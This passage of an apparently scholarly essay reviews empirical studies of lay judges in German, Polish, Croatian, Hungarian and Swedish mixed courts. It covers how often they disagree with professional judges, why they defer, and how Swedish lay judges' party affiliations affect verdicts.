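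Some administrative courts sit with three professional judges and two assessors and decide by simple majority, so the professionals can outvote the assessors whenever they agree. In a local criminal court, the assessors are usually in the majority. In Casper and Zeisel's figures, as in Rennig's, assessors have the most influence when they clearly outnumber the professionals. Where assessors are in the minority, professionals who have worked together for years can settle a case among themselves and consult the lay members only as a formality.

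This counts against the idea that assessors simply defer to whoever has legal training, since such assessors would have as little influence in the majority as in the minority. But administrative courts also differ in ways that could reduce the assessors' influence even if the numbers on the bench were the same. Their judges have a reputation for hostility to lay participation and hold a preliminary meeting before the assessors arrive, and their cases may depend more on points of law.

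#### How often they disagree

Machura also asked the administrative assessors about the last time they had served. The figures are percentages of all 301 respondents.

| | Voiced a view different from a professional judge's | Prevailed with it | Voiced a view different from the presiding judge's | Prevailed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very often | 2.7 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Quite often | 9.6 | 4.3 | 5.3 | 3.3 |
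| Sometimes | 61.8 | 33.2 | 52.8 | 26.2 |
| Hardly | 13.6 | 30.2 | 20.6 | 28.6 |
| Not at all | 5.6 | 18.9 | 12.3 | 26.2 |
| Don't know or no answer | 6.7 | 13.0 | 7.0 | 14.3 |

About 74% of the assessors had voiced a different view from a professional judge at least sometimes, and about 38% had prevailed at least sometimes. For disagreements with the presiding judge, the figures were 60% and 31%. So these assessors did speak up, but they lost more often than they won, as one would expect when the professionals can outvote them. Machura cautions that the disagreements need not have been serious. An assessor who suggested a different wording could have given the same answer as one who thought the court was about to decide the case wrongly.

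Andreas Glöckner and Landsberg found a much lower figure in a 2011 study, in which they ran decision experiments with 67 criminal assessors and also asked about their service. According to Machura, these assessors would have favoured a different result from the professional judges in only four to five percent of cases. Most also said that they had contributed to deliberations and offered dissenting opinions. These answers are consistent, since someone who disagrees in one case out of twenty will have dissented at some point in a term of several years.

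If this figure is right, deference can explain the assessors' agreement with the judge in at most 5% of cases, because in the rest they already privately favour the same result. The criminal courts would then look more like court A in the earlier illustration, with private disagreements in 50 of 1,000 cases, than like court B, with 300. But the figure depends on 67 people's recollection of views they held before a discussion that may have changed them. It also doesn't show whether the assessors formed those views freely, since an assessor may agree with the judge at the end of the hearing partly because the judge ran it.

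### Which dissents succeed

Machura analysed several factors together statistically to see which administrative assessors got a dissenting view accepted. Assessors succeeded more often if they were younger, had read at least part of the file, voiced different opinions more often, felt accepted by the professionals, or were given enough opportunity to speak by the presiding judge. Assessors in Dessau and Halle, two of the three courts in Saxony-Anhalt, succeeded less often than others. Gender, formal education and years of service made no significant difference.

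The German result fits poorly with status characteristics theory, which would normally predict more influence for older and better educated assessors. Pomorski reports that pattern in Poland. In Germany, legal training may set the judge so far apart from the assessors that differences among the assessors hardly matter. That would explain why education made no difference, but not why younger assessors did better. Younger assessors may have been more willing to insist, in which case confidence mattered more than status.

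Some of the other factors may result from success rather than cause it. An assessor whose view the court adopts will probably feel accepted and remember having had plenty of room to speak. The same objection applies to Machura's inference that strongly divergent views were less successful, which rests on the finding that assessors who said the court's decisions matched their expectations reported more influence. An assessor who prevails gets the decision she wanted, so it will match her expectations. Reading the file is less open to this objection, because 23% of the respondents had read it before the hearing, another 28% during it and 10% at both times, in all cases before the deliberation.

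Machura also measured power distance orientation, or readiness to accept authority, in his surveys. In Frankfurt, assessors who scored high on this measure took part less in the deliberation and were more satisfied with their work. In the administrative courts, the East German assessors were more inclined to defer, and assessors with this inclination voiced dissent less often. In Bochum, Machura found no significant effect.

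The Frankfurt result is also a reason not to treat assessors' satisfaction as evidence of their influence. In both studies, about 80% of assessors were satisfied with their role over their whole period of service, and a similar share would have served another term. These groups could easily include assessors who were happy to let the judge decide.

#### The need for an ally

Drawing on anecdotal evidence, Rennig estimated that assessors have close to zero chance of prevailing when they disagree with each other at the start. In the local criminal court, this is partly because one assessor cannot outvote the judge and the other assessor, so she has to persuade one of them.

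An assessor needs the other assessor's vote to outvote the judge, so outvoting would be rare even without deference. Suppose that neither assessor ever defers and that each disagrees with the judge in 5% of cases, independently of the other. Both would then disagree with the judge in only 0.25% of cases. Their disagreements will overlap more than this because they see the same hearing. If half of each assessor's disagreements are shared, both will disagree with the judge in 2.5% of cases, so the judge would be outvoted in at most one case in forty.

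A presiding judge can therefore prevail without convincing both assessors if, intentionally or not, the judge keeps them from discovering that they agree with each other. The assessors in Bochum and Frankfurt complained that they had no room of their own and had to wait in the corridor, in view of the people gathering for the trial, where they would have found it hard to compare impressions. If the judge then opens the deliberation with a proposal, each assessor may hear it before learning what the other thinks.

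### How a presiding judge can steer the panel

Influence can begin before the hearing. The presiding judge usually introduces the day's cases to the assessors in chambers, and Machura found that practice ranges from no explanation to a neutral outline to attempts at undue influence. He remarks that it matters whether the judge describes a pitiable defendant or a cunning criminal. In the administrative courts, the professional judges first discuss the case at a preliminary meeting without the assessors. The assessors join the discussion later, though they can ask questions during a longer briefing or ask the judges to put certain questions at the hearing.

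Judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers also increasingly settle criminal cases early by making a deal on the outcome, often with the judge's encouragement. The presiding judge must then explain the deal to the assessors in the light of the evidence, and they can reject it. Critics complain that judges push assessors into accepting. An assessor who refuses has to upset an arrangement that every professional in the room supports, before she has heard most of the evidence. In 2014 the Federal High Court began systematically overturning judgments based on deals, which made trial judges more cautious. Machura thinks this could strengthen the assessors, because more of each case is decided during the trial.

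Assessors may question witnesses at the hearing, but Rönnau notes that the presiding judge can reject a question as inappropriate or irrelevant. Assessors seldom ask questions. They don't know what is in the file, and in extreme cases a presiding judge takes an additional question as an insult, because it might imply that he overlooked something.

In deliberation, the judge's greatest advantage is probably knowledge that the assessors cannot check, such as how other courts have punished similar offences or how a higher court would see the case. Polish data give some idea of how reliable a judge's warning about the higher court would be. According to Pomorski, when Polish lay judges outvoted the professional judge and the professional filed a dissent, the appeal courts sided with the lay judges in 42% of cases. The warning would have been right more often than not, but wrong often enough to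 justify an assessor in holding out on a point she felt sure of. German appeal courts may have behaved differently.

Machura collects accounts of judges using less respectable methods. Some presiding judges invented reasons to postpone a case because they did not want to work with the assessors assigned to that day. Others, after losing a vote, revealed their disagreement to the party concerned, or added the word "nevertheless" to the usual announcement of the judgment. We can't tell from these accounts how common such behaviour is, but some assessors must have outvoted the judge, since only an outvoted judge needs to signal disagreement afterwards. A prosecutor can also ask for a second professional judge at the local court. People sometimes say that prosecutors do so because they fear the assessors' influence, which they would have little reason to fear if assessors always followed the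 judge.

Most assessors do not describe their presiding judges as manipulative. In Bochum and Frankfurt, 80% rated their cooperation with the judge on the last day of service as good or very good. Most were also satisfied with the explanations they received, and assessors generally trust professional judges until they see a reason not to. This trust may be a judge's most effective source of influence, because it makes manipulation unnecessary.

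Some assessors trusted the judge less after watching him at work. One wrote on Machura's questionnaire that the presiding judge's political opinions often decided the sentence, especially in drug cases. Another compared a hearing to a cabaret, because the judge greeted the defendant as an old acquaintance and then, in the assessor's opinion, sentenced him too leniently. The judge's sentence in that case seems to have stood despite the assessor's disagreement, which court records would not show.

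#### Law that the judge calls clear

Assessors seem to defer to professional judges most completely on questions of law. For a dissertation published in 2010, Baderschneider interviewed 24 professional and lay judges in administrative courts and found that lay judges do not vote against the law once the professionals have explained that it is clear. The sample is small and does not include criminal courts. The finding is still plausible, because German law binds lay judges as it binds professionals, so an assessor who ignored a clear rule would be failing in her duty.

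This is deference if the assessor relies on the judge's word that the law leaves no choice, but not if the judge reads out the provision and she can see for herself that it covers the case. Lawyers disagree about what statutes mean, and a judge may describe a common interpretation as the only possible one. To tell the two situations apart, a researcher would need cases in which a judge called the law unequivocal and a higher court later read it differently. If assessors had accepted the judge's statement as readily in those cases as in others, the clarity of the law could not be the reason.

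Of the German findings, this one is closest to the situation of lay members sitting with an AI interpreter, whose only task would be to state what the founding text requires. But the German assessors were listening to human judges whom they could question and see at work, so their behaviour is only a first indication of how people might treat a machine.

### Do filtered cases and consensus explain the low rates?

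Machura first defends the mixed courts by arguing that filtering cases before trial leaves judges and assessors little to disagree about. The argument also applies outside the criminal courts, because lawyers often discourage clients from bringing weak claims. In criminal cases, Casper and Zeisel found that judges and assessors were especially likely to start deliberation with similar impressions when the defendant pleaded guilty.

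Filtering is a good explanation for agreement about guilt but a much weaker one for agreement about the sentence. A guilty plea still leaves the court to choose from a wide range of punishments, and police and prosecutors do not filter cases by whether the punishment is obvious. If filtering were the main reason for agreement, judges and assessors should agree about guilt but still argue frequently about punishment. Siegismund's recollection that the sentence caused the most dispute gives this some support. In Poland, too, lay judges had their strongest influence on the sentence and rarely affected the finding of guilt. A low rate of lay influence on sentences would therefore need another explanation, such as similar values or deference to the judge's knowledge of the usual penalties.

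Filtering also hides how often assessors and judges disagree in the cases where disagreement is possible. Suppose 80% of cases are so clear that no reasonable person would dissent, and assessors favour a different result from the judge in 5% of all cases. Those disagreements all fall within the 20% of cases that are open, so assessors disagree with the judge in a quarter of the open cases. Filtering explains why the overall rate is low, but not who gave way in the open cases, so deliberations in such a court could be lively or very deferential.

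Machura acknowledges some exceptions to the filtering. Some parties go to civil or administrative courts because delay suits them, and prosecutors sometimes pursue powerful defendants in business cases although the outcome is uncertain. These cases could test the argument. If assessors who disagree give way as often there as in routine trials, the weakness of the routine cases cannot explain why they give way.

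The second part of the defence is that judges and assessors usually talk until they agree instead of voting. One court president told Machura that he had not seen a formal vote in almost forty years, and Baderschneider's interviewees reported none. But some presiding judges take a vote routinely. It would be useful to know whether assessors prevail more often in those judges' courts, because if they do, talking until everyone agrees must favour the judge.

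Deciding without a vote may increase assessors' deference to the judge. The discussion ends when somebody decides that the panel has agreed, and the person leading it is in the best position to decide this. An assessor who still has doubts must interrupt to say so, whereas in a vote she would be asked. Time pressure should increase deference further, since the quickest way to agree is to accept the first proposal, which usually comes from the judge.

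However, larger panels do not always divide into professionals and lay people. Machura mentions presiding judges who prevailed over a professional colleague with the assessors' votes, and professional side judges who joined the assessors. Such splits would be surprising if assessors always followed the most senior lawyer or if professionals always stood together, but we would expect them if members sometimes argued about the case on its merits. Machura describes them as occasional, so we cannot learn much from them about the ordinary case in which nobody votes.

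The defence gives good reasons to expect that judge and assessors will agree on guilt in most trials, and the figure of four to five percent fits that expectation. But it does not explain why assessors in the administrative courts voiced a different view more often than they prevailed with one. Much of that difference is probably because the professional judges hold the majority, and some of it may be due to deference.

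### What secrecy and self-report do to the figures

An assessor who says that a case would have ended differently without lay members is guessing. She knows what the judge proposed, but not whether he would have changed his mind on his own. The judge knows more about his own intentions, but may overlook the assessors' influence on what he proposes. For example, he may propose a milder sentence because he expects them to object to a harsh one. Neither side then has a disagreement to report.

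The answers also depend on the period researchers ask about. Among the administrative assessors, 66% said the professional judges had treated them very fairly on their last day of service, but only 47% said so when Machura asked about their whole period of service. A bad experience years ago can lower the second answer without affecting the first. Questions about the whole period may also lead assessors to recall a memorable case in which they prevailed, making lay influence seem more common than it was.

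The table for administrative assessors also contains a small inconsistency. About 1.3% said they had very often prevailed against the presiding judge, but only 0.3% said so about professional judges in general, a group that includes the presiding judge. In a sample of 301, those percentages represent four people and one. This does not affect the main result, but it shows that respondents did not use these categories very precisely.

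Most of the German figures are also old. Machura wrote in 2016 that the main findings had not changed since the earliest studies, probably because the mixed courts had been organized in largely the same way since the mid-1970s. That is a fair reason to keep using the figures. But the growth of deals has changed what assessors are asked to decide, and a survey from the 1990s cannot reflect the higher courts' later efforts to control deals.

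Polish researchers once compared what people said about deliberations with what happened in them. In a Polish Academy of Sciences study between 1964 and 1967, trainee judges working as court clerks observed 257 deliberations without any panel member knowing. The usual Polish panel had one professional and two lay judges, like the German local court. The observers' reports left out names and anything else that would identify a case.

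The lay judges in this study thought they had substantial influence. Of the professional judges, 46% believed lay judges had none, while 85% of defence lawyers and 73% of prosecutors thought lay judges rarely influenced verdicts. The observers saw the professional clearly dominate about 60% of the deliberations, but they saw clear lay influence on the verdict in almost 40% of cases. Lay judges formally outvoted the professional in 16 cases, or about 6%, so counting only those cases would have missed most of the lay judges' influence.

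In one observed case, for example, the lay judges wanted to suspend a sentence, but the professional judge resisted because she had recently suspended many others and feared criticism from her superiors. She eventually agreed, and the panel imposed the suspended sentence unanimously. Anyone who saw only the vote would have thought the lay judges had gone along with the professional.

German assessors may have less unrecorded influence than the Polish lay judges did. Polish professional judges had to answer to their superiors for following the state's criminal policy, and Pomorski reports that a judge could defend an unpopular verdict by saying that the lay judges had outvoted him. Some judges may therefore sometimes have welcomed being outvoted. The observers also had to decide what counted as clear influence, and they could not record opinions that nobody voiced. In 8% of the deliberations,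 the professional judge left it to the lay judges to propose a decision, and they proposed none. The observers could not tell whether the lay judges had nothing to add or preferred to wait for the judge.

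## Questionnaire studies in Croatia and Hungary

In 1993, Sanja Kutnjak Ivković distributed detailed questionnaires to 56 professional judges, 175 lay judges, 40 state attorneys (the prosecutors) and 102 private attorneys in two regions of Croatia. Researchers in Germany and Austria mostly questioned the people on the bench, but she also included the lawyers who appear before them. Attorneys are useful respondents because they watch lay judges at work and have no performance of their own on the bench to defend.

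The basic Croatian tribunal had one professional judge and two lay judges, like a German local court, but tribunals varied in size and composition with the seriousness of the offence. Lay judges served for four years and had the same rights as the professional at the trial and in the deliberation. Professional judges alone decided appeals unless a new hearing was necessary, so when lay judges outvoted their presiding judge, usually only other professionals could review the decision.

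### What the four groups reported

Lay judges seldom asked questions at trial, though they only sometimes had the opportunity. Professional judges, state attorneys and private attorneys all thought their questions were not very important. Deliberation typically began with the professional judge summing up the evidence. Professional judges said that lay judges made few comments after that, and that those comments were of minor importance. Disagreements between lay and professional judges were rare, and lay judges rarely outvoted the professional.

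All four groups nevertheless had a positive opinion of mixed tribunals, although the most common answer was only "somewhat favorable". One criticism was that lay people seemed unable to understand and apply the law. Lay judges considered the system's political function its most important advantage. Similarly, when Croatia introduced the tribunals in 1944, their advocates argued that lay judges would make criminal justice more democratic. A lay judge who thinks her role is mainly democratic may have little motive to insist on her own view of the evidence, though the questionnaires don't establish this.

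Prosecutors and defence lawyers have opposite interests in a trial, and both can hear how often lay judges ask questions, so their shared impression that lay judges asked few is probably accurate. But attorneys, unlike the judges, are not in the room for the deliberation and can only guess what happens there. Most of the lawyers in the Polish study with hidden observers underestimated the lay judges' influence, and Croatian attorneys could easily have made the same mistake.

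Lawyers' agreement is also weaker evidence of how important lay judges' questions are than of how many they ask. *Lawyers about Mixed Tribunals* (Kutnjak Ivković, 2000) compares the views of professional judges, state attorneys and private attorneys. These groups have different jobs but the same kind of legal education, so they may share a low opinion of what lay people can contribute. If status characteristics theory is right, they would rate a question lower because a lay judge had asked it. We therefore cannot tell from their ratings whether lay judges' questions were poor or lawyers undervalued them. A researcher could find out by having lawyers rate questions from real trials without knowing who asked them.

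The professional judges' opinion that lay comments in deliberation were minor has a similar weakness. The judges were present, but they were also assessing their own influence. A professional judge who changed his mind after a lay judge's remark may remember the new view as his own.

Even if the respondents were random samples, small differences between the groups could be due to chance. If about half of each group gave a certain answer, the shares among the 56 professional judges and the 40 state attorneys would have to differ by about 20 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The shares among professional and lay judges would have to differ by about 15 points.

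We also can't infer from the word "rarely" how often lay judges gave way. Suppose lay judges in two courts disagreed with the professional in 5% of cases, and outvoted the professional in 1% of all cases in the first court and 4% in the second. They would have won a fifth of their disagreements in the first court and four fifths in the second, yet a respondent from either court could reasonably call both disagreement and outvoting rare.

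### Big cities and small towns

Respondents saw more disagreement between lay and professional judges in big cities than in small towns. Kutnjak Ivković interpreted this using status characteristics theory. Under this theory, a professional judge has less of an advantage over a lay judge who is closer to them in education and occupational prestige, so the lay judge should find it easier to disagree. She advised courts to reduce these differences and to remind professional judges that lay members' contributions matter.

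If lay judges stayed silent because they agreed, those in cities should have disagreed less, since lay judges who resemble the professional should share more of his values. The city finding therefore suggests that lay judges in small towns were silent partly out of deference to status, provided that those in cities really were closer to the professionals.

That is plausible, since people with degrees and professional careers tend to live in cities. *Hungarian mixed court without representativity* (Badó, Feleky and Lőrinczi, 2016) reports that in the 1960s, lay judges in Budapest were about twice as likely as those elsewhere in Hungary to have white-collar jobs.

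Education alone might still produce only a small difference. Suppose lay judges with a degree disagree with the professional in 8% of cases and those without one in 4%, and that 60% of lay judges in the city and 30% in the town have degrees. The rate of disagreement is then 6.4% in the city and 5.2% in the town, a difference few people would notice from experience. If respondents noticed a clear contrast, the effect of education must have been stronger than in this example, or something else must have contributed.

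Disagreeing may be harder for a lay judge in a small town, who may sit with the same professional judge repeatedly and meet him outside court. City courts may also hear more contested cases, which give lay judges more to disagree about. To test whether status explains the difference, a researcher could compare city and small-town lay judges with the same education and occupation. If those in cities still disagreed more often, the status gap could not be the whole reason.

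The result also has to be reconciled with the finding that better educated assessors in German administrative courts were no more successful with their dissenting views. Both findings could hold if education makes lay assessors more willing to disagree but does not make professional judges more willing to accept their views. If so, courts that followed Kutnjak Ivković's advice only by choosing more educated lay judges might hear more objections without changing many decisions. Reminding professional judges to take lay members seriously would address their unwillingness to accept lay views, and would not require courts to exclude people with less education.

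### The Hungarian survey

Hungary's mixed courts date from 1949, when the communist government followed the Soviet model and replaced the all-professional bench in many cases with panels that included "popular lay assessors". The sociologist Kálmán Kulcsár studied these assessors in the 1960s, using a sample of 1,223 people from Budapest and ten counties. Half a century later, Badó and colleagues wanted to repeat part of his research. They expected that professional judges would still dominate, as status characteristics theory predicts, but that lay judges would participate more in a democracy than they had under a one-party state.

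Badó, Feleky and Lőrinczi (2017) describe the research in Hungarian in *Laikus és professzionális bírák viszonya a kevert bíróságban*. They took some questions from Kulcsár, with changes, and drew on Kutnjak Ivković's and Machura's studies for others. Their study relied mainly on how lay and professional judges assessed lay participation, so it shares the main limitation of the Croatian study.

The researchers hoped to survey all of the roughly 5,000 active lay judges. They planned to hand out paper questionnaires at the courts, because most lay judges were elderly and unlikely to answer online. The National Office for the Judiciary, which manages the Hungarian courts, gave permission, but its president stopped the work when some counties had almost finished, saying the management had not known what the questionnaire contained. The office later allowed an online version, which few lay judges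 completed. In the end, the researchers had answers from 348 lay judges and 109 professional judges.

The researchers considered throwing the data away. Harkai (2021), in *Excerpts from the "Empirical Research in Hungary"*, explains that they kept it because the government was already reducing lay participation and theirs might be the last study of the old system. At the end of 2016 they added interviews with ten former lay judges and five professional judges who had long worked with lay assessors.

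The respondents were far from representative of Hungary's population. Almost three quarters were 60 or older, 71% were women, and 64% had a degree, whereas about 20% of Hungarians over 15 had one. The change in their occupations since Kulcsár's time was even more striking.

| Occupation of lay judges | Budapest, 1960s | Outside Budapest, 1960s | 2015–16 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-collar | 38.4% | 19.7% | 73.2% |
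| Blue-collar | 51.8% | 63.9% | 4.5% |

The recent figures include the last jobs of people who had retired, and another 22% of respondents chose "other". White-collar work has also become more common in Hungary generally, but by much less than among lay judges. The typical lay judge in the survey was therefore much closer to the professional judge in education and occupation than the typical lay judge of the 1960s had been.

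### Did participation rise under democracy?

Lay judges' participation rose in one respect. According to Harkai, a significantly higher share of them than in the 1960s said that they formed opinions different from the professional judge's and put them forward. The researchers could not tell whether other kinds of participation had risen, because their data were not comparable enough with Kulcsár's. Professional judges still dominated the proceedings, but answers from both groups suggested that lay judges were more than "theatrical extras", and many professional judges acknowledged their contribution.

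This partly confirms what the researchers expected, but democracy may not be the cause. A lay judge in the 1960s had reason to be careful about contradicting a state official and about what she told a researcher, so some of the increase could come from franker answers. The narrower status gap is another possible cause. Status characteristics theory predicts that a retired manager with a degree will contradict a judge more readily than a factory worker will, whatever the political system. The survey cannot separate these explanations, because the political system and the lay judges' backgrounds changed over the same period.

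But the lay judges also became older and more female. If a society expects less of women or retired people, this should have reduced the lay judges' influence, other things being equal. Kulcsár worried that a high proportion of pensioners would lower the position's prestige. The rise in voiced disagreement suggests that education and occupation outweighed these effects, if status caused the rise.

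The sample alone could also have produced a rise. If 40% of lay judges voiced different opinions in both periods, but people who speak up in court were twice as likely to answer the recent survey, they would make up 57% of its respondents. The survey would then show an increase of 17 percentage points although nothing had changed. This is a serious possibility because only about 7% of lay judges answered. Respondents from different counties had very similar backgrounds, which the researchers take as a reason to trust the main relationships in the data but not the exact percentages. However, outspoken people could still have been more willing to answer in every county.

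### How well status explains the answers

In both countries, the comparisons hold the judge's formal powers roughly constant. Croatian judges in cities and small towns worked under the same procedure, and Badó and colleagues write that Hungary had made no relevant change to the law since Kulcsár's research. The power to run the hearing may explain why professional judges spoke more than lay judges everywhere. But differences in status can explain why lay judges disagreed more in cities than in towns, and more in 2015 than in the 1960s, which the power to run the hearing can't easily explain.

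The evidence is weaker because the same people reported both the lay judges' standing and their influence. For example, lay judges might disagree with the professional judge in 5% of cases in both a city and a town. If the professional judges in the city respect their lay colleagues and remember four out of five disagreements, while those in the town remember only two, the questionnaires would show disagreement in 4% of cases in the city and 2% in the town. Status would have affected what the professional judges remembered, but not how often lay judges disagreed. To avoid this, a researcher could take each lay judge's education and occupation from the court's list and have someone else, such as a court clerk, record the disagreements.

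Lay judges may also have disagreed rarely overall because they really did agree, particularly in Hungary, where professional judges could influence who sat with them. According to *Hungarian mixed court without representativity*, courts assigned lay judges to cases by tradition or at the request of the professional judge. A judge who can ask for particular lay judges may choose people who see cases as he does. He may also avoid people who argue, and a lay judge who knows this may keep quiet in order to sit again. Any of these would make disagreement rare, and they would be difficult to distinguish with a questionnaire.

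Neither group said that it wanted compliant lay judges. When the researchers asked for the three most important qualities in a candidate, about 55% of lay judges and 56% of professional judges included independent thinking, while only 16% and 10% included an adaptable personality. Life experience was the most popular choice in both groups. But 62% of professional judges and 55% of lay judges wanted the courts to take over the selection of lay judges from local councils, which would give professional judges even more influence over who sits with them.

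Kulcsár offered another explanation that does not depend on education or occupation. He attributed the lay judges' passivity partly to the institution and partly to how they understood their role. The judgment has to fit the law, and the professional judge is responsible for it. A lay judge who thinks her own judgment is just as good may still defer, because the professional will have to answer for the decision. Raising her status would not remove this motive, but giving her a share of the responsibility might, for instance by requiring her to sign her own reasons.

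The professional judges' attitudes also matter. The Hungarian researchers sorted these into four types, which they called fairness, fair aristocratism, self-distancing aristocratism and ambivalence. Harkai reports that judges' views of their own role affected how far they protected lay members' procedural rights, but that as a rule they tried to keep as much autonomy as possible when deciding the case. A lay judge could thus have every opportunity to speak and still have little effect on the result because the professional wants to protect his independence, whatever the members expect of one another.

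Together, the two studies support status characteristics theory as part of the explanation for why lay judges speak up more in some courts than in others. They are weaker support for it as an explanation of why lay judges so rarely outvote professionals, because the researchers did not know how often lay judges privately disagreed. The comparison between Croatian cities and towns is the better evidence because the courts operated at the same time and under the same political system.

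### Reforms since the studies

Hungary has sharply reduced the role of lay judges. After 1990 many people called for a return to juries, which the country had used until the First World War, but in the 2000s the National Election Commission and the Constitutional Court blocked a proposed referendum. The government then reformed criminal procedure to keep lay judges only in military and juvenile cases. The Ministry of Justice argued that a totalitarian state had introduced them in 1949 to control the courts, and that a state under the rule of law should use them only where they make justice fairer or more effective.

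The argument about origins is weak because Germany and the Nordic countries have similar courts without that history. The survey also does not support the common view among Hungarian lawyers that lay judges did nothing useful. *Hungarian mixed court without representativity* leaves open whether the government wanted to restrict independent institutions or whether lawyers had persuaded it to adopt their preferences.

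Croatia still has mixed courts, where lay judges serve for a fixed term, according to Hans and colleagues. Those who hear juvenile cases must have educational credentials or practical experience relating to young people. Hungary's remaining lay judges also serve because of their special knowledge of military matters, teaching or psychology. Like workplace knowledge in the labour courts, such expertise should make these lay judges defer less than ordinary ones, at least on questions within their field. A teacher on a juvenile panel might defer to the judge about what the law permits but keep to their own view of whether a fifteen-year-old boy understood what he was doing.

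## Votes and verdicts in Nordic courts

Swedish courts write dissents into their judgments, but few researchers have counted them. Jokkala (2008), in *Man märker att folk tycker olika, men på papperet ser det ut*, found that the national courts administration kept no statistics on dissent. The latest count he could cite was by two media students, Elisabeth Berggren and Lotten Bruun, who went through the 9,370 criminal cases of the Stockholm District Court in 1992. The court was unanimous in 97% of them, and earlier counts gave similar figures. The count does not show how often lay judges were outvoted in the other 3%, about 280 cases, and how often the professional was.

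*Politics in the Courtroom* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2015) gives a more detailed count from a study of violent crime at the Gothenburg District Court. Between 2009 and 2012, at least one member of the court dissented in the judgments on 8% of defendants. A lay judge dissented in about 5% and the professional judge in about 3%. Each court had one professional and three lay judges, so whenever the professional dissented, lay judges had outvoted the professional. These figures include disputes about the sentence, and only 4% of judgments had a dissent on guilt.

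Dissent was probably more common in Gothenburg because violent crimes give judges more to disagree about than the average criminal case. Among lay judges from the centre-right and far-right parties, for example, a rape charge raised the chance of a dissent on guilt by about six percentage points, while the average chance for all lay judges was below 2%. If the professional lost the same share of split decisions in Stockholm as in Gothenburg, about three in eight, lay judges outvoted the professional in about 1% of Stockholm's criminal cases. This estimate is rough because the two counts are almost twenty years apart.

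Lay judges may defer heavily to the professional judge even though the professional lost three out of eight open disagreements. The count includes only disagreements that remained after deliberation, and lay judges who nearly always give way can still win most of those, as in court B of the earlier illustration.

### Lay judges by lot

Anwar and colleagues studied whether a verdict depends on which lay judges hear the case. Swedish political parties nominate lay judges, and each party's share of the pool matches its share of seats on the municipal council. Parliament introduced this rule in 1975, after a council with a Social Democratic majority had appointed only Social Democrats. Jokkala points out that no rule requires a balance of parties in the individual trial. Chance therefore largely determines whether a defendant faces a member of the Sweden Democrats, a nationalist party opposed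 to immigration, or of the Left Party (*Vänsterpartiet*), which is socialist and feminist.

Gothenburg had almost 350 lay judges from nine political parties. Coordinators gave each about 15 dates for the coming year, long before anyone knew which cases would come up. They formed groups of three, trying to mix genders, ages and parties, and then mostly assigned the groups to courtrooms in list order. For murder and rape cases, however, they tried to find groups with some experience. The lay judges learned which case and which judge they had only when they arrived. Because substitutes often stepped in, the data contain 793 different groups of three.

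To check that people were assigned to cases at random, the economists tested whether the make-up of a panel was related to the defendant, the charges or the defendant's criminal record. Two of their 40 tests were significant at the 5% level, the number expected by chance.

The data cover 956 cases and 1,152 defendants, counting defendants once for each case they appear in. They include all the court's cases of murder, manslaughter, rape, other sexual assault, robbery and aggravated assault, and random samples of its cases of simple assault and unlawful threats. The main analysis excludes the 9% of defendants who fully admitted guilt. For the rest, it compares the share of charges that ended in conviction on panels with and without a member of a given party, holding constant the professional judge, the charges and many features of the defendant and the panel.

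On average, having a Sweden Democrat on the panel made no difference to the share of charges ending in conviction. But with a Sweden Democrat, that share was 17 percentage points higher when the defendant had an Arabic-sounding name and 16 points higher when the defendant was under 21. A Left Party member raised it by 14 points when there was a female victim and had no significant effect when there was none. The party's feminism can explain this result, but a generally severe attitude to crime cannot, because surveys show that Left Party supporters are less keen on long prison sentences than Social Democrats. Members of the large centrist parties mostly had no significant effect.

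The estimated effect of a Sweden Democrat on the panel was 26 points larger for defendants with Arabic-sounding names than for others, but given the margin of error, the difference could be anywhere from about 6 to 46 points. Sweden Democrats sat on 9% of panels and 22% of defendants had Arabic-sounding names, so only about 20 defendants in the main analysis would have had both an Arabic-sounding name and a Sweden Democrat on the panel. The Left Party estimate is more precise because it rests on nearly a hundred defendants.

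A revised draft of *Politics in the Courtroom* repeats the figures of 17 and 14 points. The abstract of the published article (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson 2019) reports bias in the same three groups of cases but gives no percentages. The direction of the effects is therefore the same in the working paper and the published article, but the exact sizes are best attributed to the drafts.

Asylum cases show a similar pattern. Anwar and colleagues cite a 2015 working paper by Linna Martén, who found that Swedish courts were more likely to reject an asylum appeal when a Sweden Democrat was among the lay judges. This finding makes it less likely that the Gothenburg result for Arabic names, which rests on one court and about 20 defendants, is an accident.

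### Changed minds and changed votes

A lay judge can affect a verdict through her own vote or by influencing her colleagues. Lay judges in Gothenburg sat with different colleagues from case to case, so the economists could compare how each one voted alongside different people. When the victim was female, lay judges were 13 percentage points more likely to vote to convict on a charge if a colleague came from the Left Party. When the defendant had an Arabic name, they were 28 points more likely to do so if a colleague was a Sweden Democrat, although this estimate is very imprecise.

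Some of these changes may only reflect dissent aversion. A lone Social Democrat who would acquit may join three colleagues who want to convict, although they would win without her vote. Anwar and colleagues suggest that lay judges may want to spare the judge the work of writing up a dissent, or to stay on good terms with colleagues they will meet again. But if the court is split two to two and the Left Party member persuades the Social Democrat to convict, an acquittal becomes a conviction. The economists call this a sway effect.

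Left Party lay judges seem to have persuaded some Social Democratic colleagues to convict in cases with female victims. A Left Party member raised convictions much more on panels with a left-wing majority, where typically at least one of her two lay colleagues was a Social Democrat. If she had contributed only her own vote, her effect should have been similar on other panels, because Social Democrats and centre-right lay judges were about equally likely to convict without a Left Party member on the panel.

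For a more direct test, the economists simulated a court in which lay judges did not influence one another. They estimated each lay judge's probability of voting to convict from the judge's party and other characteristics and the facts of the case. Then they drew three lay votes at random from these probabilities, added the professional's actual vote, and convicted if at least three of the four votes were for conviction. Lay judges on the same case shared part of the random draw because they had all heard things missing from the data, such as a convincing witness. The economists ran the simulation 500 times and compared the simulated verdicts with the real ones.

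A further simulation added only dissent aversion. The simulated courts initially split in about 20% of cases, compared with 4% of real verdicts, so the economists switched the dissenting votes in 80% of the split cases to match the real courts' rate of unanimity. They could then see how much of the apparent influence on colleagues would arise even if nobody had changed her mind.

| Increase in percentage points | Left Party member, female victim | Sweden Democrat, defendant with Arabic name |
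|---|---|---|
| Convictions, real verdicts | 14.2 | 23.0 |
| Convictions, simulated without influence | 11.6 | 21.7 |
| Colleagues' votes to convict, real votes | 14.3 | 25.4 |
| Colleagues' votes to convict, dissent aversion only | 10.5 | 23.7 |

These figures differ from the 17 and 14 points because they count a defendant as convicted if the court upheld at least one charge. By this measure, 18% of a Left Party member's effect on verdicts came from winning over a colleague whose vote was decisive, compared with less than 6% for a Sweden Democrat. Nearly all the rest came from the member's own vote. Randi Hjalmarsson, one of the three economists, also stressed this point in the University of Gothenburg's *Lay judges' political affiliations affect verdicts in Swedish criminal cases*.

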